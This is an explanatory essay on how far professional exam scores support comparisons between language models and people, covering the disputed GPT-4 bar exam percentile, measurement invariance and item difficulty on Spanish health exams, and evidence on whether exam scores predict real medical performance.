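The Illinois chart for July suggests that a standard deviation of 34 is too large. Only about 4 percent of Illinois candidates scored 330 or more. If 77 percent of them were taking the exam for the first time, as was typical nationally, at most about 5 percent of first-time candidates could have scored that high. A normal curve with that standard deviation puts 11 percent of first-time candidates at 330 or above. Illinois may differ from the rest of the country, but if the national spread is also narrower, GPT-4's percentile would be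 slightly higher.

The July chart also allows a check that doesn't need a normal curve. It puts 270 at the 37th percentile and 298 at about the 68th. Among July candidates who scored at least 270, GPT-4's percentile is therefore

(68 − 37)/(100 − 37) = 49 percent

This group includes some repeaters, who tend to score lower, so GPT-4 might rank a little lower among first-time candidates alone. A fair summary of these estimates is that GPT-4 scored at about the middle of those who passed.

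A normal distribution is a reasonable guess, because Martínez notes that NCBE's graphs of multiple-choice scores look roughly normal. But the real distribution could be lopsided. A candidate gains nothing professionally from scoring far above the pass mark. Alexander reports that Martínez compared this to a military fitness test, where someone who needs to run a mile in seven minutes may not train to run it faster. If many candidates stop studying once they feel safe, more scores will cluster just above 270. Suppose 36 percent of first-time candidates score between 270 and 298, instead of 32 percent, and 30 percent still score below 270. GPT-4 would then rise to the 66th percentile of first-time candidates and the 51st of those who passed.

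The written rank among those who passed, the 15th percentile, depends on another questionable assumption. Martínez removed every written score below 135, half the usual pass mark, on the assumption that nobody could pass with one. But a candidate with 145 in multiple choice and 130 in writing has 275 points and passes in every state. Martínez acknowledges that the assumption is implausible but expects the errors in the two halves of the exam to balance out. Because GPT-4's 140 is so close to the cutoff, including candidates who passed with written scores below 135 would probably raise its written rank by a few percentiles, but the rank would still be low.

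### Checking the score itself

The calculation so far assumes that GPT-4's score of 298 is correct. To check the multiple-choice half, Martínez bought the official questions and ran GPT-4 on them 50 times, varying the instructions and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. GPT-4 averaged 75.6 percent, closely replicating the original 75.7. Neither the temperature nor the choice between the two original sets of instructions made a significant difference.

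Both sets were quite similar because they told GPT-4 to answer as if it were taking the bar exam. Martínez then tried a bare request to answer the question and a tailored version that also included sample questions with explained answers. The last column below adds the unchanged written score of 140 and applies the normal curve from above.

| Instructions | Correct answers | Scaled multiple-choice score | Total | Percentile among first-time candidates, whole exam |
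|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 70.9% | about 150 | 290 | 53rd |
| Original | 75.7% | 158 | 298 | 62nd |
| Tailored | 79.5% | about 164 | 304 | 69th |

Changing only the wording moves GPT-4 by 16 percentiles among first-time candidates, more than switching the comparison group from July candidates to first-time candidates does. Real candidates know which exam they are taking and have practised on sample questions, so the tailored version is arguably the closest to their conditions. GPT-4 could have scored higher on this part than OpenAI reported.

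The written half is harder to defend. Martínez found three ways in which the marking departed from official practice:

| | Official marking | Marking of GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Detailed guidelines for each question | Sample "good" answers from Maryland, whose marks are unknown |
| Markers | Graders trained to mark the bar exam | A law professor and a lawyer who reported no such training |
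| Consistency | Graders first mark 30 practice essays blind and compare their marks | No blinding at first; other lawyers later marked selected answers blind |

The Maryland examiners describe the sample answers as neither average nor necessarily perfect, so a marker who finds that an essay resembles one still does not know whether it deserves a 4 or a 5. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not reproduce the official process. They said that they had debated each mark and aimed to be conservative, and that outside lawyers gave marks at least as high as theirs. They also published the answers so that others could judge them. These checks make a large error less likely, but the outside lawyers had no official guidelines either.

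A small error in GPT-4's written score would change its percentile considerably. Martínez calculates that if the score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 48th percentile to the 31st among July candidates and from the 42nd to the 24th among first-time candidates. It would also fall below the 5th percentile among those who passed, but mostly because the method sets an artificial floor of 135 for that group and the lower score would be 131.

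### The researchers' reply, and the pass

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th-percentile figure. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. OpenAI declined to comment when the reanalysis appeared in a journal the following year, according to Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* (2024).

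The pandemic argument doesn't answer the main objection, because the Illinois charts for July 2018 and February 2019 both predate the pandemic. GPT-4's rank still drops from the 90th percentile among the February candidates to the 68th among the July candidates. The point about essay scores would matter more if trained examiners confirmed the higher marks. The abstract of the final paper, published in April 2024, gives the score of 297 and says that GPT-4 passed, but gives no percentile.

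Martínez does not dispute that GPT-4 passed. Its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark, so its written score would have to fall from 140 to below 112 for it to fail. On the proportional conversion that the researchers seem to have used, that is a drop in its average from 4.2 out of 6 to about 3.4. Trained examiners might well have taken off a few tenths of a mark, but an average reduction of 0.8 across all eight questions is much less likely. Even in Arizona, where the pass mark is 273, the written average would have to fall below 3.5. Unlike the other results, the pass does not depend on a reference group. However, GPT-4 passed an assembled practice exam, not an official sitting.

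### Bar exam results in 2025 and 2026

Newer models do much better at multiple choice. Descrybe (2026), a company that sells legal AI, tested ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 questions like those on the Uniform Bar Exam. The models answered 88.5 to 93.5 percent correctly. Descrybe ran the test to promote its own product, so it had little reason to overstate the three models' scores.

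GPT-4's tailored and bare scores suggest that each extra percentage point correct was worth about 1.6 scaled points. If this holds at higher scores, the weakest of the three models, with 88.5 percent correct, would score about 179 points out of 200. Martínez's estimates put 175 points at the 96th percentile of first-time candidates, so even this model would outscore nearly all of them. This assumes that Descrybe's questions were about as hard as those on the practice exam.

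The reference group also matters less at the top of the scale. In Martínez's conversion table, a total score of 300 ranges from the 90th percentile among February candidates to the 48th among those who passed. A total of 340 is above the 99th percentile among February candidates and at the 90th among those who passed. A model that scored 179 in multiple choice would need 161 in writing to reach 340, and multiple-choice tests cannot establish whether it would score that high in writing.

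Expert marking is expensive, and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) gives this as a reason for leaving out the written parts.

*Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reports the first language model system to reach the pass mark with the exam's original question format and official grading scale. The researchers trained one model on questions in that format and had it check its own answers. The system has not yet been tested on the written part of the exam, so it has met only one of the requirements for candidates.

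Descrybe compares AI systems with each other, and the Japanese study uses a pass mark, so neither result supports a claim like "top 10 percent". The Thai bar exam study is an exception because it has a stated reference group of 42 people preparing for the exam.

There is limited time left to repeat the GPT-4 comparison on the American exam. In July 2026, 44 jurisdictions still used the old multiple-choice part, while ten had moved to the NextGen exam, which will replace it over the next two years. NCBE reports each NextGen result as a single score between 500 and 750, with no separate scores by section or question type, so candidates' results will no longer show a gap like the one between GPT-4's multiple-choice and written ranks.

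## Whether the same score means the same thing for a model and a person

Suppose a model and a law graduate both score 298 on the bar exam. They may have earned their points on different questions, and one may know much more law than the other. Exam bodies have gathered evidence over many years about what a score shows about a person, but that evidence does not automatically apply to a model.

### Construct validity

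Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists call such an ability a construct because nobody can observe it directly. An examiner can see that a candidate answered 140 of 200 questions correctly, but has to infer how much medicine the candidate knows. Kearns (2025) draws the same distinction for AI in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Users care more about whether a system can do mathematics, for instance well enough to file their taxes, than about its score on a particular mathematics benchmark.

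The psychologist Samuel Messick described two threats to inferring ability from a test score. A test can cover too little of the ability, as when a multiple-choice exam for doctors doesn't include examining a patient. Scores can also depend on something unrelated to the ability, as when a slow reader runs out of time. Both threats apply to models, but they can take different forms. Time pressure hardly affects a model that finishes a paper in minutes, but a missing X-ray or a memorised question can change its score considerably.

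Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a test designed for people to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but it would not mean what it means for a person, so a reading of zero would not indicate death.

### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the property that people or systems of equal ability have the same chance of each response, whichever group they belong to. If *X* stands for the answers to the test, the formal condition is

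F(*X* | ability, group) = F(*X* | ability)

F is the probability distribution of the answers, and the vertical bar means "given". If the condition holds and you know a test-taker's ability, also knowing whether it is a person or a model doesn't help you predict its answers. A history exam in English would break the condition if two candidates knew the same amount of history but the one with weaker English got more questions wrong.

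Sühr and colleagues illustrate a check of this property with a personality questionnaire. One item, about whether the respondent is inventive, is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, open-mindedness explained about 36 percent of the variation in answers to this item. When they gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the figure was about 6 percent. They conclude that the item can't be used to measure GPT-4's personality.

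This example is limited evidence about exams. The 470 people had different personalities, while the 100 sets of answers came from one model and differed mostly by chance. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, open-mindedness might explain little of the variation in those answers too. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a single model as a population is disputable. Personality questions also have no right answers, unlike exam questions.

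### One item with two difficulties

For exams, psychologists often use a logistic model of each item. The chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. Researchers often set the scale so that 0 is the average ability in some group and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

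Take an invented item about the side effects of a rarely used drug, with *a* = 1. Few candidates remember the drug, so its difficulty for people is 1. A model has read about it many times, so its difficulty for models is −1. For a person and a model who both have an ability of 0, the chances are

1/(1 + exp(1)) = 0.27 for the person

1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73 for the model

Differential item functioning is a difference between groups of equal overall ability in the chance of answering a particular item correctly. Guessing narrows this difference but does not remove it. If two test-takers of equal overall ability have about a 27 and a 73 percent chance of knowing the answer, and each guesses among four options when they don't know it, their chances of answering correctly become about 45 and 80 percent.

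On an exam of 100 such items with no guessing, the model's expected score would be 73. A person would need an ability of 2 to have the same expected score, and that is two standard deviations from the model's ability.

Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose half the items are like this one and the other half need practical judgement, with a difficulty of −1 for people and 1 for models. The table shows how many correct answers each would expect at an ability of 0:

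| | 50 recall items | 50 judgement items | Total | Total with 70 recall and 30 judgement items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 13 | 37 | 50 | 41 |
| Model | 37 | 13 | 50 | 59 |

The model and the person get the same score on the first exam, though they are good at different things. On the second exam the model scores 18 points higher, even though neither one's abilities have changed.

To find items that are unfair to one group, exam bodies usually compare test-takers from different groups who have the same total score. If men and women who scored 60 out of 100 have very different success rates on item 12, something may be wrong with that item. This method can find only items that behave differently from the rest. If every item were two units easier for models, the results would be identical to those of models that were two units more able. But the answers can show whether the models' advantage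 is the same on every item.

### The Spanish exams of January 2026

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) examined this with four exams that Spain held in January 2026 to allocate specialist training posts to doctors (the MIR exam), nurses, psychologists and pharmacists. All four exams give four options per question, award three points for a correct answer and deduct one for a wrong answer. After the authorities annulled some questions, 839 remained.

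The researchers tested four models: GPT-5.2, at three levels of reasoning effort, and Claude 4.5 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. They ran each of these six setups with a neutral prompt and with one that asked for an expert's answer, for a total of 12 configurations. The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt, answered 795 items correctly, or 94.8 percent. The weakest, Haiku with the neutral prompt, got 85.2 percent.

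They then compared the share of candidates who answered each item correctly with the share of the 12 configurations that did, which was possible for 828 items. The last column gives the rank correlation between the two shares, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means unrelated orders.

| Exam | Items | Candidates' average | Models' average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
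| Nursing | 210 | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 209 | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| All four | 828 | 62.5% | 93.2% | 0.40 |

(The candidates' averages leave out blank answers.)

The correlation of 0.40 might be low only because the models did so well. All 12 configurations answered the same 668 of the 828 items correctly, so the models' results can't rank those items by difficulty. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated models that performed like very strong candidates. They took each item's difficulty from the candidates' results and gave the simulated models the same advantage on every item, chosen so that their average matched the real models' average.

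Even with so many ties, the simulated correlations averaged 0.63, and 95 percent fell between 0.59 and 0.66. None of the 2,000 simulations produced a correlation as low as 0.40. On 147 items, every configuration was right but fewer than half of the candidates were. The simulation predicted about 51 such items. The models' advantage therefore seems to be much larger on some items than on others, a pattern that differential item functioning would produce.

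The gap between 0.40 and 0.63 may be somewhat exaggerated. Six of the 12 configurations are versions of GPT-5.2, and they probably make many of the same mistakes. If the simulation treated them as separate test-takers, it overstated the precision of the study's success rates, and the expected correlation should be lower. García-Hidalgo and colleagues also note that they ruled out only a uniform advantage, and that another explanation with a single scale of difficulty might fit.

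The ceiling may explain some of the variation between exams, since the correlation is highest in psychology, where the models made the most mistakes, and lowest in medicine, where they made the fewest. Four exams are too few to establish this, and the researchers do not treat the differences between exams as real. Among the 160 items that at least one configuration got wrong, the correlation was 0.34. Leaving out the other items removed the ties but did not bring the correlation closer to 0.63. However, it also removed most of the items that people found easy, which would tend to lower the correlation.

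Each configuration took each exam only once, and randomness in a single run tends to weaken a correlation. The confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.45 accounts for the choice of items but not for variation between runs.

### Where the candidates' results came from

The human data also have weaknesses. García-Hidalgo and colleagues used the share of candidates who chose each option, but they do not say who collected these figures. If a coaching firm collected them from its own customers, those candidates may have been better prepared than candidates overall. The researchers had to reconstruct the success rates for psychology, and ten nursing items had no usable figures. On the three exams with published success rates, the correlation was slightly lower, at 0.36.

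They also had no individual answer sheets, so they could not run a formal test of differential item functioning, which would compare a model with candidates who had the same total score, item by item. The exam authorities could fill part of this gap by releasing item facilities for, say, the top 5 percent of candidates. If the models' pattern of errors resembled that group's, the low correlation would be due more to the models' high ability than to their being machines.

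### Wrong answers, long options and missing images

On 147 items, the most popular answer among candidates was wrong. (This is a different set from the 147 above, although 77 items belong to both.) Candidates averaged 24 percent on these items. The models averaged 80 percent on them and 96 percent on the rest. The models therefore avoided most of the errors that were common among candidates, but these items were harder for them too.

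The study mostly found differences between models and people, but when models made mistakes, they chose much the same distractors as people. Of their 672 wrong answers, 63.7 percent were the wrong option that candidates chose most often. If the models had chosen among the wrong options in the same proportions as candidates who erred, the figure would have been 64.9 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. This does not mean that people and models share the same misunderstandings, because some distractors are closer to the truth than others.

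García-Hidalgo and colleagues also checked whether the exams gave away answers through their wording. They trained a simple program on 11 features, such as the length and position of each option. Without any medical knowledge, it picked the correct answer 34.4 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Always choosing the longest option did just as well, at 34.6 percent. That strategy would earn about 13 percent of the available points under the official marking, while blind guessing would earn nothing on average.

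Both models and candidates could exploit this pattern. The models got 93.2 percent on items that the program solved and 91.7 percent on the others, but candidates also found the first group easier. Adjusting for that left no clear sign that the models benefited from the cues. The check covers only a few features, and it can't show whether a model had seen similar questions in training.

The testers supplied images by hand for the medical exam but withheld them for nursing and pharmacy. In medicine, the models averaged 89.9 percent on items with images and 96.6 percent on the rest. In nursing and pharmacy, they averaged 71.2 percent on image items and 95.1 percent on the rest. Human candidates had seen the images, so withholding them made these items harder only for the models. This probably lowered the overall correlation a little, but it can't be the main cause, because the correlation was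 lowest in medicine, where the models had the images.

The study made one attempt to examine how a model reached its answers, using an AI judge to classify 238 explanations that GPT-5.2 gave for correct answers. The judge labelled 59 percent of them as recall and 35 percent as clinical reasoning, but in medicine the share labelled clinical reasoning was 62 percent. This is weak evidence about what the exam measures in a model, because no clinician checked the labels and an explanation may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

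### Studies that found no correlation, or a stronger one

In *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT*, Pohlmann, Glienke and colleagues (2025) compared six models with German medical students on 207 orthopaedics questions from final-year exams. About 180 students had answered each question. None of the models' results correlated meaningfully with the students' success rates. Pohlmann and colleagues conclude that models solve the questions differently from people.

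*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how well people and models judge their own accuracy, but it also compares their success rates item by item in three experiments. In one experiment, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. None of the tasks was a professional exam.

| Items | People | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish exam questions, 828 (García-Hidalgo and colleagues) | Exam candidates | 12 configurations, averaged | 0.40 |
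| Orthopaedics exam questions, 207 (Pohlmann and colleagues) | About 180 students per question | 6, each separately | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Sketches to identify, 20 (Cash and colleagues) | 164 recruits | 2, with 30 runs each | 0.52 and 0.87 |
| General trivia questions, 22 (Cash and colleagues) | 110 recruits | 4, with 100 runs each | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| Questions about one university, 30 (Cash and colleagues) | 110 recruits | 4, with 100 runs each | 0.50 to 0.71 |

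Averaging explains part of the contrast between the two sets of exam results. A single model's answer to an item is either right or wrong, which is a much cruder measure than the average of 12 configurations. If the panel is as reliable as García-Hidalgo and colleagues assume, one configuration alone would correlate at roughly 0.3 with the candidates. That is still too high to fit the orthopaedics results, even allowing for their sampling error of about 0.14 either way.

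A narrower range of difficulty could explain more of the difference. A correlation shrinks when the questions are all about equally hard, because there is less variation to predict, and university exams often have few very hard questions. If the students' success rates varied half as much across questions as the Spanish candidates' did, a correlation of 0.3 would fall to about 0.16, and chance could explain the remaining difference.

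The orthopaedics data may also contain errors. The results list the same correlation for "ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT 4o", and a test found no difference between them, although ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4o were different generations of model. One model's answers may have been entered twice. DeepSeek-R1 also did surprisingly badly. The reported significance test against Ortho GPT, the specialised model that did best, implies that DeepSeek-R1 missed at least 117 of the 207 questions. If some of its answers were recorded wrongly, those errors would be unrelated to question difficulty and would push the correlation towards zero. The study is therefore weak evidence that the questions people find difficult are unrelated to those models find difficult.

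The type of question probably explains most of the variation in Cash and colleagues' work. They chose the questions about the university so that nobody could look up the answers. One asked whether students rated engineering courses higher than fine arts courses. People and models had to rely on general assumptions, and where a common assumption was false, both would tend to be wrong. The general trivia questions depended on exact figures, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. People averaged 11.5 out of 22 on these, about what guessing would give.

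A ceiling effect can't explain this contrast, because no model came close to a perfect score on either set. But the sets are very small, and with 22 questions a measured correlation of 0.21 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, so even the trivia result does not contradict the Spanish one.

Professional exams include questions that test an exact figure, such as a filing deadline, and questions that describe a case in which the obvious diagnosis is wrong. On this reading, question difficulty for people and models should match more closely on the second kind. An evaluator who knows what share of candidates answered each question correctly could test this by sorting the questions into the two kinds and then comparing difficulty within each.

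### The same models in another language

Item difficulty also shifts when the models stay the same and only the language changes. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 small open models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same 400 MMLU questions in seven. They used the logistic model to estimate each item's difficulty separately in each language.

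The average correlation between two languages was about 0.5 on both sets. For the mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Some problems kept nearly the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved by almost the full range. Difficulty was more stable in science and medicine than in subjects such as business and the humanities.

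These models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and many of them presumably handled Telugu or Swahili poorly, so leading models may be more consistent. But if the same models' results before and after translation correlate at only about 0.5, the Spanish correlation of 0.40 between models and people is less remarkable than it looks. The result also adds to the doubts about translated exams. When the Israeli researchers gave GPT-4 an English version of a Hebrew exam, the translation may have changed which questions were hard for it, even if the total score stayed about the same.

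Dhar and colleagues traced the instability to particular items. They used the quarter of the items whose difficulty was most stable across languages as anchors to line up the scales, then looked for other items that had become harder or easier relative to the anchors. The same method could be useful for comparing people and models, but an evaluator would need some items known to be equally hard for both, and nobody has yet established which exam questions those are.

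### The dispute over human tests

Sühr and colleagues (2025, revised May 2026) argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. Test makers choose and calibrate the items on a particular group of people, which does not include models. The ability itself may also be different in models, because psychologists developed concepts such as intelligence and personality by studying people. They say a model's score does not measure the human trait unless someone shows that the test works the same way for models.

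*AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing plain percentages with the logistic item model and adaptive testing, in which the next question depends on the answers so far, as in some admissions tests. The paper cites work in which 50 well-chosen items ranked models in nearly the same order as a benchmark of almost 1,000. The same methods can expose faulty items, since weak models should not do better on a question than strong ones.

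Zhuang and colleagues propose estimating each item's difficulty from the answers of other models rather than from those of people. They say that item characteristics depend on the group that takes the test, and that comparing 9.12 with 9.9, which looks trivial to a person, can confuse a model. An ability of 1.6 on such a scale means 1.6 standard deviations above the average model, which does not show how the model compares with a newly qualified doctor.

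In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) warn against simply reusing human tests on AI, because what indicates ability in people may not indicate it in a machine. Quick thinking tends to go with intelligence in people, for example, but small models usually answer faster than large ones without being more capable. The paper proposes using the methods of human testing to build new tests. An evaluator would first identify the abilities that explain how AI systems perform, which for a medical assistant might include clinical reasoning and communication. The evaluator would then write items to measure those abilities and check that the scores are consistent and predict something useful.

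All three papers accept the statistical methods but reject the idea that a scale calibrated on people applies to models without further evidence. They disagree mainly about whether existing questions are worth keeping. Zhuang and colleagues would keep them and recalibrate. Sühr and colleagues want to start again with abilities defined for machines, and they doubt that anyone can yet say what a representative sample of models would be, since thousands of published models derive from a few originals. Kearns is also cautious, because the main "ability" that the standard methods extract from models' benchmark scores often turns out to be a stand-in for model size.

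A human baseline requires people to take the test too, so neither recalibration nor a new test for machines is enough. Wang and colleagues recommend checking each item for differential item functioning when people and AI systems are given the same items. Removing the items that fail would make the comparison fairer, but the official pass mark would no longer apply.

### Counting correct answers and measuring ability

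The argument of Sühr and colleagues weakens claims about a model's ability, but not reports of its score. In the Spanish study, GPT-5.2 answered 202 of the 203 medical items correctly. Establishing that result takes an official answer key and an accurate record of the model's answers, and doesn't depend on measurement invariance. García-Hidalgo and colleagues likewise treat the scoring as sound and the inference from scores to professional competence as untested.

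Comparing the number of correct answers is also valid if the testing conditions are comparable, even without evidence that the items measure the same thing for a model and a person. For example, GPT-5.2 answered more items correctly than the average candidate, who got about 65 percent. Passes and ranks on a particular paper can be compared in the same way, because exam bodies award them based on marks.

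Predictions about other exam papers are less secure. Estimating the model's score on another paper requires questions it has not seen, but people and models need not find them equally hard. Predicting that the model will keep beating people by the same margin is riskier, as the invented exam with more recall items showed. Sühr and colleagues also warn that a gap between people and models on one task may not hold on another. Evaluators can check whether the margin holds by repeating the comparison on several years' exam papers.

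GPT-5.2 may know more medicine than the candidates it outscored, but the score alone can't establish that, however large the lead. On the logistic model with *a* = 1, the gap between 99.5 and 65 percent could reflect a difference of about 4.7 units in ability, or it could mean that the questions are 4.7 units easier for models. The answers alone can't separate these explanations.

Sühr and colleagues might reply that people never read a bare count as only a count. People care about exam results because of what they seem to imply, and Sühr and colleagues argue that publicity about the bar exam encourages misplaced trust. Their example is three lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for citing cases that AI had invented. The example doesn't show that an exam result influenced the lawyers, but the general worry is reasonable and is a good reason to publish the count together with the limits on what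 it means.

An experiment could reduce some of the uncertainty about ability. A closed-book exam rewards memory, which is probably where models have their largest advantage over people. An evaluator could recruit recent candidates, give them all the same new questions, and allow half of them textbooks and plenty of time. If the half with textbooks came close to the model's score, much of the model's lead over ordinary candidates would come from recall. If they still fell far behind, memory would be a less likely explanation.

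## What an exam score says about professional work

Exam scores matter to patients and clients mainly as a forecast of how well a doctor or lawyer will do the work. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts later performance at something else, such as a job. Researchers have measured it for doctors and found that it is real but small. There is much less evidence for AI models, and most of it concerns medicine.

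### One requirement among several

A bar exam doesn't test whether candidates can calm a frightened client, and a multiple-choice medical exam doesn't test whether they can notice that a patient is getting worse. Licensing bodies can accept these gaps because they don't rely on the exam alone. *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* points out that doctors also take practical tests and must gain experience from medical school until the end of their specialty training. Lawyers usually need a law degree and have to pass a character check.

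When a person passes a licensing exam, the result adds to what the licensing body already knows from the other requirements for a licence. The body can also infer other abilities, because a person who has learned enough pharmacology to pass can almost certainly read a chart, ask a patient a follow-up question and recognise an emergency. A model that passes has met none of the other requirements, and it may lack the abilities that usually accompany this knowledge in people.

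### Exam scores and patient deaths

The best evidence on how people's exam scores relate to their professional work comes from American hospitals. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) studied 455,120 hospital stays of patients treated by 6,898 newly trained hospitalists (doctors specialising in hospital care). The exam was for a specialist certificate, which doctors seek after getting their licence. Patients whose doctors had scored in the top quarter were 8.0 percent less likely to die within seven days (95 percent confidence interval 3.1 to 13.0) and 9.3 percent less likely to return to hospital within seven days than patients whose doctors had scored in the bottom quarter.

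About 3.5 percent of all the patients died within seven days, so the difference amounts to roughly three deaths per 1,000 stays. The relative difference shrank to 3.5 percent when Gray and colleagues counted deaths within 30 days. Exam scores had no clear link with 30-day readmissions or length of stay.

The exam still predicted outcomes better than supervisors' ratings did. Supervisors had rated the same doctors at the end of their training, after watching them work, and these ratings predicted none of the outcomes.

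Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, compared 1,744 doctors' scores on the American medical licensing exam with the outcomes of 150,907 patients they treated in Pennsylvania for five common conditions, including pneumonia and stroke. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with 6 percent lower odds that a patient would die in hospital (odds ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). In this sample 26.6 of every 1,000 patients died, so a score one standard deviation higher corresponds to about 25.0 deaths per 1,000.

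An earlier analysis by John Norcini and colleagues found a reduction of 5.51 percent, but it used the same hospital data, so its similar result is not independent confirmation. The newer study also came from within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam and has an interest in showing that it works.

No exam could predict patient deaths very well, because doctors account for so little of the variation in the likelihood of death. Abulela and colleagues attribute about 5 percent of that variation to doctors and 12 percent to hospitals. Other things about a doctor also matter besides exam scores. Patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17 percent lower odds of dying, a difference as large as the one associated with three standard deviations of exam score.

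Studies of other exams have found similar links. ABIM, the board that certifies American internists, reports a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists who took its continuing knowledge test. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter again had an 8 percent lower death rate within seven days. However, these patients were treated in the two years before the test, so the study doesn't show that scores predict later outcomes. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links poor results in postgraduate medical exams to later sanctions against doctors.

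None of this proves that the knowledge tested in the exam saves lives. Doctors with high scores may also be more diligent or have trained at better hospitals, and researchers can't assign exam scores to doctors at random to rule this out. A licensing body can mostly ignore this problem, because a score that only identifies diligent people still helps it decide whom to license. The problem matters much more when evaluating a model. If exam scores predict good care because diligent people do well at both, then to that extent a model's high score isn't evidence that it would provide good care.

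An evaluator could put a model's score into the Pennsylvania result anyway. A model three standard deviations above the average doctor would get

0.94³ = 0.83

or 17 percent lower odds of death. But the result describes differences among licensed doctors, and no model was treating patients in the study. Models and people also tend to find different questions hard, so even the same score needn't reflect the same knowledge.

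### Exam questions against hospital records

Comparable evidence for a model would show whether its exam answers predict how it handles real cases. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, using MedQA, the set of American practice questions. For each question, they took the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, and searched the records of a large teaching hospital for ten patients whose doctors had written it in their plan. Seven models then answered both the exam questions and the matching real cases.

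The key measure, which Alaa and colleagues call α, is a model's accuracy on the real cases whose exam question it had answered correctly. The last column below is calculated from their results. If *A* is the accuracy on MedQA and *R* the accuracy on all real cases, the accuracy on cases whose exam question the model got wrong is

(*R* − *A*α)/(1 − *A*)

| Model | MedQA | All real cases | Real cases, exam question right (α) | Real cases, exam question wrong |
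|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Every model did worse on the real cases than on the exam questions, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 71 to 28 percent. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict performance on similar patients, because α is only slightly higher than the accuracy on all real cases.

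That comparison understates the link, because "all real cases" includes the ones used to calculate α. Four of the seven models were 27 to 36 percentage points more accurate on cases whose exam question they had answered correctly than on the others. A correct exam answer therefore helped predict which cases those models could handle, though this may partly be because some diseases are easier to recognise than others, both in exam questions and in patients' notes.

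The exam was a much worse guide to which model to choose. GPT-4 led Llama 3 by 17 points on MedQA but trailed it by 20 on the real cases. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two scores is −0.06. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, which helps explain its poor result, but leaving it out raises the correlation only to 0.18. Seven models are too few to establish whether MedQA scores predict which model will do better on real cases.

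The format probably caused some of the drop. Unlike a hospital record, MedQA offers answer options, and the models' MedQA scores fell when the researchers added more of them. MedQA also has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, compared with what doctors write in their notes. Its case descriptions contain little beyond the facts needed for the answer, while real notes are full of medical details irrelevant to the decision.

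The matching was also rough. Two patients who receive the same drug may have little else in common, and Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that there may be better ways to find similar cases. They propose that hospitals run these checks on their own records and publish how well each benchmark predicts performance there, which they could do without sharing patient data.

### The call to retire medical exams as benchmarks

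The computer scientist Deborah Raji, who worked on that study, goes further in the journal *NEJM AI*, where she, Daneshjou and Alsentzer (2025) argue that researchers should stop relying on medical exams to measure progress. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, they object that exam questions leave out the complications of real cases, can't be adapted to different clinical tasks, and cover what doctors know but not what nurses and other staff know.

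Raji told Science News that optimism created by high exam scores was leading hospitals to use these systems on real patients. A review had found that only 5 percent of studies of language models in health care used real patient data. The proposed replacements for exams are based on actual use: tests built from the questions that staff and patients ask a model, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and lists, published by hospitals, of the AI products they use.

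Raji also said that multiple-choice questions don't indicate performance "even for real doctors". The hospital studies contradict this if it means there is no link between scores and performance, but the link is too weak to tell a patient much about a particular doctor. The stronger objection is that an exam score can't substitute for testing a model on the task it will do. If a hospital wants a model to summarise doctors' notes, it should test how well the model summarises them.

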